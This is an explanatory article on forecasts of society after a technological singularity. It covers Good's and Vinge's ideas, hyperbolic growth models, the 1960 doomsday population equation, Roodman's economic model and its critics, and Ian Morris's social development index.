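# Society after a technological singularity: the main forecasts, their methods, and how historians treat such transitions

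## What a technological singularity would be, and what a forecast of the society after it must say

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change faster than people can predict or keep up with. Most writers expect this intelligence to be artificial intelligence (AI), though some think it could also come from enhanced human brains or networks of people and computers. Society afterward might differ from today's as much as an industrial city differs from a band of hunter-gatherers. Some economists, historians and AI researchers have tried to describe that society. Others think no one can, and some of them define the singularity as a point beyond which such forecasts are impossible.

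### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. He summarized the conversation in a single sentence, in his own words, that does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann knew ancient history in great detail and used it to make forecasts. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not happen.

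In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good expected these machines to design all their successors, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also wrongly predicted that someone would probably build one before 2000.

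Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human machine intelligence in a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. This is the earliest use in this sense that the editors of the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction have found. Vinge compared the event to the centre of a black hole, a transition no one could see through. He was complaining partly as a novelist, because a writer who set a story more than a century ahead now had to include a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

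Ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If the singularity was not going to happen, he wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Performance has not leveled off. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year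 over six decades.

### Three claims under one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings of the term in use. Most fall into three groups, which Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, separated into claims that a person could accept or reject individually.

Accelerating change is the mildest account of a singularity. On this view, technology helps people make better technology, so change speeds up, and the next fifty years will bring more novelty than the last fifty. A bolder version, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made famous, holds that the acceleration follows curves smooth enough to put dates on future inventions.

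An intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out in three steps. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Each step holds unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. The argument depends most on the last step, which requires that intelligence can be compared across systems, though Chalmers allows that a critic might deny this. It also requires each generation's advantage to more than offset the rising difficulty of the next improvement. Yudkowsky expressed this second condition as a number, borrowing from nuclear fission. Each improvement must set off, on average, more than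 one further improvement of similar size, and if the average is below one, the gains die away.

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, a Forethought paper, distinguishes three feedback loops that AI could close by improving AI software, improving chip technology or expanding chip production. The researchers expect the software loop to close first, since training a new model takes far less time than building a factory.

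The remaining claim, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, is that prediction has a limit. People have produced all past technology and societies. Once something smarter takes over that work, present-day people may be unable to anticipate the results.

The three claims support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. A forecaster who extends the present trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the intelligence explosion, which implies that progress would by then be much faster than the trend. The forecast also contradicts the event horizon, which implies that no one can forecast past that arrival. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Economic growth that sped up over ten thousand years, for example, would support accelerating change but leave open whether machines can redesign themselves.

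### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Many long-run forecasts measure change by gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. At 3 per cent a year, roughly the pace of recent decades, the doubling time is about 23 years.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, so its doubling time never changes. An economy of size 100 that grows 3 per cent a year reaches 200 after about 23 years, 400 after 47 and 800 after 70. The economy eventually becomes enormous but stays finite at every date.

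In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes an example that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Even if the doublings continue without end, their times add up to only four years.

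| Years elapsed | Exponential: doubles every two years | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

Someone who saw only the first two rows could not tell the columns apart.

Sandberg discusses a single equation that covers both cases. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate

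X′ = g · X^φ

where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is less than 1, the percentage rate falls as knowledge accumulates. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. How far φ exceeds 1 matters a great deal. Start with X at 1 and g at 0.03. With φ at 2 the formula reaches infinity in about 33 years, with φ at 1.1 it takes about 333, and with φ at exactly 1 it never does. A forecaster who estimates φ from patchy historical data is therefore estimating the one number that decides whether there is a singularity in the formula at all.

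Few if any people believe that growth would actually become infinite. Sandberg notes that economists usually choose equations that rule this out, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. He thinks this too hasty, since a model can fit the past and the near future well and fail only close to the infinite point. The predicted date is then a warning that some other process must take over. Genewein and colleagues agree that in finite systems frictions bend such curves into an S shape long before they reach infinity, but they add that nobody yet knows where frictions would begin to slow progress when AI automates AI research. The possible outcomes therefore range from a modest speeding-up to a transformation that stops only near the limits of physics.

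### Why a limit to prediction threatens every forecast

If the strong form of the event horizon is true, no one can forecast the society that comes after it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess. To predict where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move, you would have to play as well as it did. By the same reasoning, to predict what a superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task) would do with the world, you would have to be superintelligent yourself.

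A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict with great confidence that it will win, because the player knows the program's goal and its ability. The same method is harder to apply to a future superintelligence, because nobody has fixed its goals or those of the people who might control it. Forecasters would then have to predict those goals rather than each step a superior intelligence would take. This is some progress, since the people who build such systems have at least some influence over what they are for.

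Vinge did not hold consistently to the strong claim that the society after a singularity is unknowable. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that it is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. Yet his 1993 essay described minds that copy and merge, human-level machines doing drudge work inside larger ones, and possible human extinction. It also urged people to set the starting conditions with care, which makes little sense if no one can know anything about what follows from them. By the time of a conference talk, Vinge (2005) had softened the claim, calling what lies beyond "less knowable" than what came before.

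The softer claim leaves forecasting possible, but anyone who describes the society after a singularity has to say what stays the same across it. They might assume that the rhythm of earlier transitions continues, that scarcity and competition persist, or that the laws and companies in place when the change begins survive it. A reader can test a forecast by asking how it would change if its assumption were false.

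### The two transitions that serve as models

Forecasters who look to history usually start from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People in the Near East took up farming from about 9500 BCE, and people in China, Mesoamerica and elsewhere did so independently over the following millennia. Farming fed far more people from the same land, and most of them settled in villages. The industrial revolution, conventionally dated to about 1760–1840, began in Britain and then spread to the rest of Europe and North America. Coal-fired machines took over work that muscle, wind and water had done, and output per person began a sustained rise.

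Historians have disputed how sudden the agricultural and industrial revolutions were, and these may not be the right models for a singularity. In 2005 Vinge listed agriculture among the possible comparisons but thought the closest was the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. The choice of comparison matters because people carried out both revolutions and remained in charge of the resulting societies, while the rise of humankind went less well for the other animals.

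### The position at the end of 2026

When Chalmers wrote in 2010, most of the debate took place in internet forums, popular books and the workshops of a small institute. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Genewein and colleagues now describe AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do) as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. They list results that AI had produced by 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid motion, hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft fixes. The people who build AI systems now raise a question that mainly futurists used to discuss, and they raise it with governments and financial institutions. In October 2026 Jack Clark,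 a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

### What a forecast has to answer

To describe the society after a singularity, a forecast must give more than the singularity's date or the growth rate after it. The following sections use the same six questions to compare the forecasts.

- Who works? If machines can do every task that people are paid for, wages may stop being the way most people live, and a forecast has to supply something in their place. Vinge expected the squeeze to start early, with truly productive work falling to an ever smaller elite.
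- Who owns the machines, and the land and energy they need? An economy can double every year and still leave most people with nothing. Vinge hardly touched on this.
- Who rules? The possibilities include elected governments, a single company or army, and the machines themselves. Vinge thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.
- Who or what makes up the population? It might include altered humans, or software minds that anyone with a computer can copy. Income per person means little until the forecaster has decided who counts as a person.
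- What do people value? Vinge argued that ideas of good and evil rest on separate, unchanging minds and would fit badly once minds could merge.
- Does the new state last? In one of the meanings Sandberg lists, the singularity is the moment of fastest progress, after which change slows down. Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformations may be likelier than a single step, in which case a forecaster also has to say how long after the singularity the description is meant to hold.

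## Extrapolating world population and output: the 1960 doomsday equation and Roodman's model

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on that day. Unlike most dated forecasts of a singularity, this one can already be checked against what happened. How it went wrong helps in judging a later forecast that applies similar mathematics to the world economy and arrives at a date around 2047.

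### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster's group thought people were different because they can talk to one another. People who communicate can form coalitions, and a larger coalition copes better with the hazards of nature, so a bigger human population should grow faster. The group wrote this assumption as an equation in which the growth rate rises with the number of people. Its solution is

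N = C / (t_c − t)^k

where N is the population, t is the date, t_c is the date at which N becomes infinite, and C and k are constants to estimate from history. From 24 estimates of world population, starting at the time of Christ, the group got C = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t_c = 2026.87. With k so close to 1, the formula comes down to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. In Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, the matching exponent φ would be about 2.

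The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke. The 1960 paper gave a margin of plus or minus five and a half years.

Putting dates into the formula shows how well it did.

| Start of year | Population by the formula (billions) | Real population (billions) |
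|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

This was a good forecast for thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it came closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Umpleby titled a 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that world population was still slightly ahead of the formula in 1994, the halfway point.

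The formula required population growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then fell to about 1 per cent. Because the population grew faster than the formula required during the 1960s, it rose above the predicted total. The required rate overtook the actual one in the mid-1970s, but the predicted total took another twenty years to catch up with the actual population, so comparing only the totals would have revealed the formula's failure two decades late.

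The formula was also bound to fail near its doomsday date, whatever people did. In 1962 the statistician Harold Dorn objected that a human population cannot double in less than nine months, as Newkey-Burden (2026) recalls in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*. The formula implies a doubling time below nine months from the spring of 2025.

When the predicted doomsday came, the world had about 8.3 billion people and was adding less than 1 per cent a year. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Hart (2026) recounts with some amusement in *News just in* that the BBC rang a mathematician to ask about the end of the world.

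Von Foerster's group wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, though no world authority brought this about. Some governments pushed for smaller families, but birth rates also fell in countries whose governments never did, as contraception became easier to get and more women went to school and took jobs. Cohen said that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

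### The loop between people and ideas

The 1960 paper did not spell out how a larger population speeds up its own growth. Economists have since done so, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces their reasoning. It runs in a circle:

1. More people have more ideas. Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone.
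2. Ideas raise output. Only one farmer at a time can use a particular plough, but every farmer can use the idea of the plough.
3. Output feeds more people. Before the industrial revolution most people lived close to subsistence, and extra food went mainly into keeping more children alive. Living standards hardly rose.
4. The larger population has ideas at a faster rate, and the circle starts again.

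In 1993 Michael Kremer turned this into a model that leads to the doomsday equation in a few lines of algebra. Output is Y = A·P^a, where A is the level of technology, P is the population, and a is less than 1 because land is limited. If everyone lives on the same bare income m, then Y = mP, so P^(1−a) = A/m, and population grows 1/(1−a) times as fast as technology. If each person also has the same small chance of a useful idea, technology grows at the rate b·P, and population must grow at the rate b·P/(1−a). Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, which is almost exactly what von Foerster's group found. Kremer tested the relationship on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. He found that the growth rate rose with population to the power of 1.0 or 1.2, depending on the version.

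*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) plain-language account, uses a worked example to make the role of ideas clearer. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation the economy can add 4 units to each input, which triples them all, and output rises ninefold to 36. A generation later, output reaches 1,764. If technology stays at its starting level, output instead grows from 1 to 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth.

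The third step of the circle failed when extra output stopped producing extra people. In the demographic transition, societies move from high birth and death rates to low ones. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, while the world got much richer. The economist Oded Galor argues that fertility fell because advancing technology made schooling pay better, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each one.

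People still have ideas, and ideas still raise output, but without the third link the number of people looking for ideas no longer rises with output, so growth loses the source of its acceleration. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that growth in the number of people is the ultimate source of steady growth in income per person, in which case growth should fade as populations level off. Roodman doubts that the explanation is so simple, because population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. A rising share of people in research may have made up for slower population growth, but that share cannot rise for ever. Several economists argue that AI could restore the link between output and the search for ideas, because output can buy more machine researchers even when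 it no longer leads to more children.

### Roodman's model of the world economy

David Roodman wrote his paper in 2020 for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy and posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. He aimed to take an outside view, forecasting from the record of past cases rather than the details of the present one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they add this kind of evidence. For instance, someone planning a new kitchen should ask how long other people's kitchens took before adding up the days in the builder's schedule.

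An inside view of the world economy starts from what economists know about it now. Population growth is slowing, the richest countries have grown at a steady pace for two centuries, and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up. Together these suggest growth of 2.5 per cent a year or less later this century. Roodman's outside view ignores all of this and is based on how fast the world economy has tended to grow at each size. Its obvious weakness is that an outside view usually draws on many similar cases, but there is only one world history, so Roodman had to treat 36 points along a single series as his sample.

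The series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, which makes a gross world product of $1.6 billion. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. Roodman's equation is, informally,

growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

where y is gross world product, s is a constant, and δ is a small steady loss as knowledge and equipment decay. The exponent B decides the shape of the future. It corresponds to φ − 1 in Sandberg's equation, so growth is exponential when B is zero and hyperbolic when B is above zero.

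Kremer and others had fitted similar curves, but they added the errors to a smooth path. In Roodman's version, each shock affects everything after it. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, because smaller economies grow more slowly. He could then simulate history thousands of times with different random shocks. In one run shown in his essay, growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE.

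Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes three and a half times as large. Starting from 2019, half the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity merely possible, but in the model it remains almost certain, with a chance of only about 10^−69 that a path never explodes. That figure assumes the equation is right, and Roodman acknowledges that the chance it is wrong is far larger.

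The date is much less firm than the probability makes it look.

| Series that Roodman fitted | B | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

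Population and output grew at almost the same rate for most of those twelve thousand years. The date in the last row is more than a century later mainly because its data include the fall in birth rates. Another of Roodman's checks is a bigger problem for the forecast. When he stopped the preferred output series in the year 2000, the median explosion came in 2031. Adding nineteen more years of data delayed it by sixteen years, to 2047.

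### How far recent growth is below the model's path

A little algebra shows why. Leave out the shocks and the small loss term, and the growth rate is g = s·y^B. When output grows at rate g, the growth rate itself grows at rate B·g. It follows that 1/g falls by B every year, and it reaches zero, where growth is infinite, after

1 / (B·g) years.

With B at 0.55 and growth of 3 per cent a year, about the pace of recent decades, output would explode in 60 years, or about 2079 counting from 2019. At 2 per cent it would take 91 years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 per cent a year and gives roughly 50 years. For an explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, the world economy would already have had to be growing at about 6.5 per cent a year and doubling every eleven years, which it was not.

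The model gives 6.5 per cent because it calculates growth from the size of the economy, not from the previous year's growth. By its rule, an economy growing at 3 per cent should be about a quarter the size of the real one in 2019. The doomsday equation showed the same pattern, with its curve still passing close to the population totals after the actual growth rate had stopped matching the rate it implied.

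Roodman found the same thing by a stricter test. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated output up to that date and checked where the real figure fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Those for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. The model therefore predicted too little output for the industrial revolution and too much for recent decades. A popular Slate Star Codex essay, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), charted the shrinking doubling times as a nearly straight line pointing to the early twenty-first century.

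None of this rules out a new acceleration, but the 2047 date should carry little weight, because the same exponent gives a date some decades later when applied to the world's actual growth rate.

### Whether ancient data can show hyperbolic growth

A more basic objection concerns the distant past, which supplies most of the case for acceleration. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) examined what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate rose along with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He concluded that premodern data are too poor to establish this.

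Roodman's own description of his sources shows how uncertain the historical data are. Scholars have copied and adjusted one another's population figures for decades, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. One widely used database has a stated margin of error of 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. No estimate of world income per person exists for most dates before 1500, and Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that it moved with population. In his series, income per person therefore falls slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think that European incomes rose.

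Garfinkel fitted only the population data up to 1700 and estimated an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth. He gave the result little weight because the data are too poor to settle the question either way. He also noted that other growth patterns fit about as well. Growth might have jumped between long periods of steady rates, as in Robin Hanson's growth modes. Or each era might have had irregular growth with its own rough ceiling, which Garfinkel thought the most likely of the alternatives. He doubted that one equation could cover foragers, farmers and factory owners, because they increased output in such different ways.

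Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in strict proportion to size, which would put B at 1. A singularity only requires B to be above zero, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He also argued that the claim that history "roughly" follows some curve is untestable, because any curve will fit if the leftover differences count as error. The analyst must state beforehand how the errors should behave, for instance that they should be random and unrelated to one another. A long run of errors in the same direction then counts against the curve.

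That is a fair demand, and few people who draw such curves have met it. Roodman's model does not meet it well either, since its errors come in runs, high through the nineteenth century and low in recent decades. He said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. He also checked whether bad ancient data could distort the result by scaling all the old figures up or down according to their uncertainty. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a general bias in the old figures would not matter much, but it leaves open Garfinkel's doubt about whether they trace the right shape between 5000 BCE and 1500.

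*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) supports him on this. Yakovenko refitted the doomsday equation to current population estimates and found that it fits well only from about 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. Before 1700, population followed a slower curve with a singularity in 3130. Von Foerster's group had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, but on current estimates a forecaster at the end of the seventeenth century would have missed by about 1,100 years. The date looked stable because the data already included the industrial-age growth that produced it.

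Yakovenko then replaces the point of infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This extrapolation also lacks a stated error model, and it may soon prove wrong. The United Nations already put the population at about 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects another sixty years of growth.

Given this dispute, the evidence modestly supports acceleration in general but gives little support to any particular curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* reaches a similar conclusion, calling the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit. If growth came in jumps, the next jump could still be large, but a smooth curve fitted to the past data would not help predict its timing.

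### Explosion or collapse

Roodman does not expect infinite output in 2047. Like Sandberg, he takes an infinite result as a warning that the model has left something out. Inventions take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. His equations also fix the share of output that goes into each use, whereas people change their behaviour as conditions change. And the economy depends on a limited flow of energy and natural resources.

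He tested the last of these with a simulation. In the basic version, an economy with labour, capital, skills and technology barely changed for centuries and then exploded. When he added natural resources that renew slowly and shrink as the economy uses them, the explosion came about a thousand years earlier. Resources then plunged, causing output to fall too.

Another pair of simulations differed only in their starting stocks of capital, skills and technology, which were 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the larger stocks took off around 1800, while the other decayed and never recovered.

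Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it might spike or plunge. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a spike. He argues that standard growth theory predicts steady growth only because economists build it into their models. In the best-known model, Robert Solow's, technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. In models where output affects technology and population as well as depending on them, steady growth is a rare special case.

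The argument is mathematically sound, but it assumes that output still leads to more people, or to something that can have ideas in their place. Output stopped leading to more people with the demographic transition. The conclusion is also hard to test, because it allows output to soar, crash or follow some complicated path in between, and excludes only steady growth, which the richest countries have had for two hundred years. Roodman replies that those two centuries may be a pause in a much longer pattern. Another fifty years of growth at 2 or 3 per cent would make that view difficult to defend.

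### What the curves leave out

Even if von Foerster's curve had been right, it would have predicted the size of the population and almost nothing else. The equation does not indicate how people would have lived, or under what government, as their numbers grew. His paper warned that future generations would be "squeezed to death", yet even in 2020, with the 26.6 billion people the formula gives, the world would have been less crowded on average than Britain is now. The average person would still have had a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the formula's population became infinite.

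Roodman's curve gives total output, which describes society even less. The line he drew towards 2047 reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, more than $3 million for each of nine billion people. Divided equally, that would make everyone rich, but one company could also own nearly all of it, or machines could be producing mainly for other machines. Roodman remarks that if AI systems do the accounting a century from now, they may count the welfare of artificial minds as part of world output, in which case the meaning of the total would itself depend on who counts as a member of society.

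The curves are smooth because they leave such things out. Roodman's chart rescales time so that hyperbolic growth becomes a straight line. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from that line, although each changed how most people lived and worked.

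## Ian Morris's index of social development

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, tried to measure more about societies than their population or output. His social development index scores a society's ability to get things done, from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. Morris built it for *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), a book about how a few countries around the North Atlantic came to dominate the planet. Some scholars thought the West had held an advantage since ancient times, while others thought it had pulled ahead only in recent centuries, largely by luck. Morris believed the two sides were arguing about different things because they had never agreed on what to compare.

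Morris extended the scores into the future almost as an afterthought, and the result surprised him. It also interested American intelligence officials. According to The Chronicle Review (2013), he gave a seminar on his data to a dozen people connected with the National Intelligence Council, which prepares a report on global trends for each new administration.

### How Morris calculates a score

Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, an e-book on his methods, chose four traits that he could estimate, however roughly, for an Ice Age camp as well as a modern city:

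- Energy capture is all the energy that each person uses in a day, as food, fuel and raw materials.
- Organization is hard to measure directly, so Morris uses the population of the largest city instead.
- War-making capacity is the strength of a society's armed forces.
- Information technology combines how many people can read and count with the tools they have for storing and sending information.

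The society that ranked highest on a trait in the year 2000 gets 250 points for it, and every other society, at every date, gets points in proportion. Morris weighted the traits equally because he saw no good reason to favour one. The highest possible total in 2000 is 1,000, though later societies can score higher.

In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk about his book of the same name, Morris (2013) explained the scores for city size. Tokyo, the largest city in 2000 with 26.7 million people, earned 250 points, so one point represents 106,800 residents. New York, with 16.7 million, gave the West 156.37 points. London in 1900, with 6.6 million, gave it 61.8. Ancient Rome, with about a million, scored 9.36.

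The average American used about 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, which sets one energy point at 920 kilocalories. Romans at the height of the empire used about 31,000, or about 34 points. Rome's total score is 43.3, including 0.12 of a point for its legions and 0.04 for literacy.

The information scores depend much more on Morris's judgement. He gives a society up to 100 points for literacy and numeracy, then multiplies them by a factor for its technology. Japan in 1900 gets 30 points, multiplied by 0.01 because its technology was still mostly pre-electrical, for a score of 0.3. Japan in 2000 gets 100 points, multiplied by 1.89, a factor Morris based on how common telephones, televisions, computers and internet hosts were, for a score of 189. The points for literacy and numeracy a little more than tripled, and the rest of the 630-fold rise comes from the factors he chose.

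Morris scores only the most developed region, or core, of the East and of the West at each date. His West consists of the societies descended from the first farmers of south-west Asia, so its core was in or around Iraq, Egypt and Greece for most of history. It spanned the Atlantic by 1900 and was in the United States by 2000. The eastern core was in China until Japan joined or replaced it.

### The ceiling and the break

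| Date | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 3000 BCE | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| 1 CE | 43.3 | 34.2 |
| 700 CE | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| 1200 CE | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| 1700 CE | 41.0 | 45.3 |
| 1800 CE | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| 1900 CE | 170.2 | 71.1 |
| 2000 CE | 906.4 | 564.8 |

By these scores, the West led from the end of the Ice Age until 541 CE, the East led until 1773, and the West has led since. Morris concluded that both camps were wrong, because the West first took the lead long before the last few centuries but lost it to the East for about 1,200 years.

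The Roman Empire and Song dynasty China both peaked at about 43 points, more than a thousand years apart. Morris attributes this ceiling to energy. Farming societies got their heat and motion from plants, muscle, wind and water, and could not get much past 30,000 kilocalories per person per day. The western score fell by a third in the six centuries after Rome's peak, and the eastern score fell by 15 per cent between 1200 and 1400. Neither side went far beyond the ceiling until British entrepreneurs in the eighteenth century learned to turn heat from coal into motion.

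On an ordinary graph, both curves are almost flat until 1800 and then turn nearly straight up. Morris prefers a logarithmic graph, on which every doubling takes up the same height. There the scores rise at an increasing rate through most of the record, and he describes the last two centuries as an extreme case of a very old trend. In *How Big Should Historians Think?* (2011), a review of Morris's book, the historian Kenneth Pomeranz wondered why Morris would deny a break when his own index behaves so differently after 1800.

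The scores fit Pomeranz's account better. The western total took about 9,000 years from the start of the record to double. The next three doublings took roughly 2,750, 2,150 and 1,900 years, and the one after that took about 60. Growth sped up a little over the farming millennia and then jumped. A smooth curve fitted to these scores would predict too little growth during the industrial revolution, as Roodman's did.

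### What the index measures

Pomeranz accepted that a crude index was worth trying, but thought Morris should have called his a measure of power, not development. Early empires could usually defeat stateless peoples in war without giving their own subjects a better life. He also argued that a society controls its surroundings only if it can keep doing so, and "having a big wrecking ball does not constitute control". He thought the name mattered morally, because destroying a less "developed" society can sound like progress, while destroying a weaker one does not.

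Morris had expected this kind of objection. He insists that a high score does not show whether people are worthier or happier, and that modern Japan is more developed than medieval Japan in the same neutral sense that it has more electricity. Pomeranz found this neutrality hard to maintain in practice, and quotes Morris's remark that the squalor of early farming villages was "clearly what people wanted", although no one can know what the villagers wanted.

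He also criticises the arithmetic. War-making and information have grown so much since 1900 that earlier societies score almost nothing on them. Before the industrial revolution, energy supplies 75 to 90 per cent of most total scores. In 1800, East and West differ in energy use by 6 per cent, which is well within any reasonable margin of error. Yet this gap is worth over two points, more than four times what the West gains for all its military progress between 3000 BCE and the age of Napoleon.

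Energy use is also a poor guide when comparing fairly similar societies. When Pomeranz wrote, North Korea used nearly twice as much energy per person as the Philippines. He also questioned using the size of the largest city as a measure, because it hardly changed between Roman times and 1800 while the share of people living in towns rose.

Morris answers that the traits mostly rise and fall together, so other sensible choices of traits would give much the same curve. Energy alone produces a similar shape until the twentieth century. He also doubled the information scores for the centuries after printing spread, and the change was invisible on an ordinary graph. This is a good defence of the curve's general shape, but it also implies that for 15,000 years the index is mainly an estimate of energy use.

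Those estimates are partly guesswork. For ancient societies, Morris works from archaeological finds and from better-documented societies with similar crops and tools. He compares the index to chainsaw art and says that it is certainly wrong. To test how much its errors matter, he raised every western score by 10 per cent and lowered every eastern one by 10 per cent, then did the reverse. Both sides still had long periods in the lead, although in one version the West led only 56 per cent of the time. Changes of 20 per cent destroy the pattern, but they also imply absurd results, such as imperial Rome coming within five points of industrial Japan in 1900. Morris therefore thinks his errors are probably below 10 per cent.

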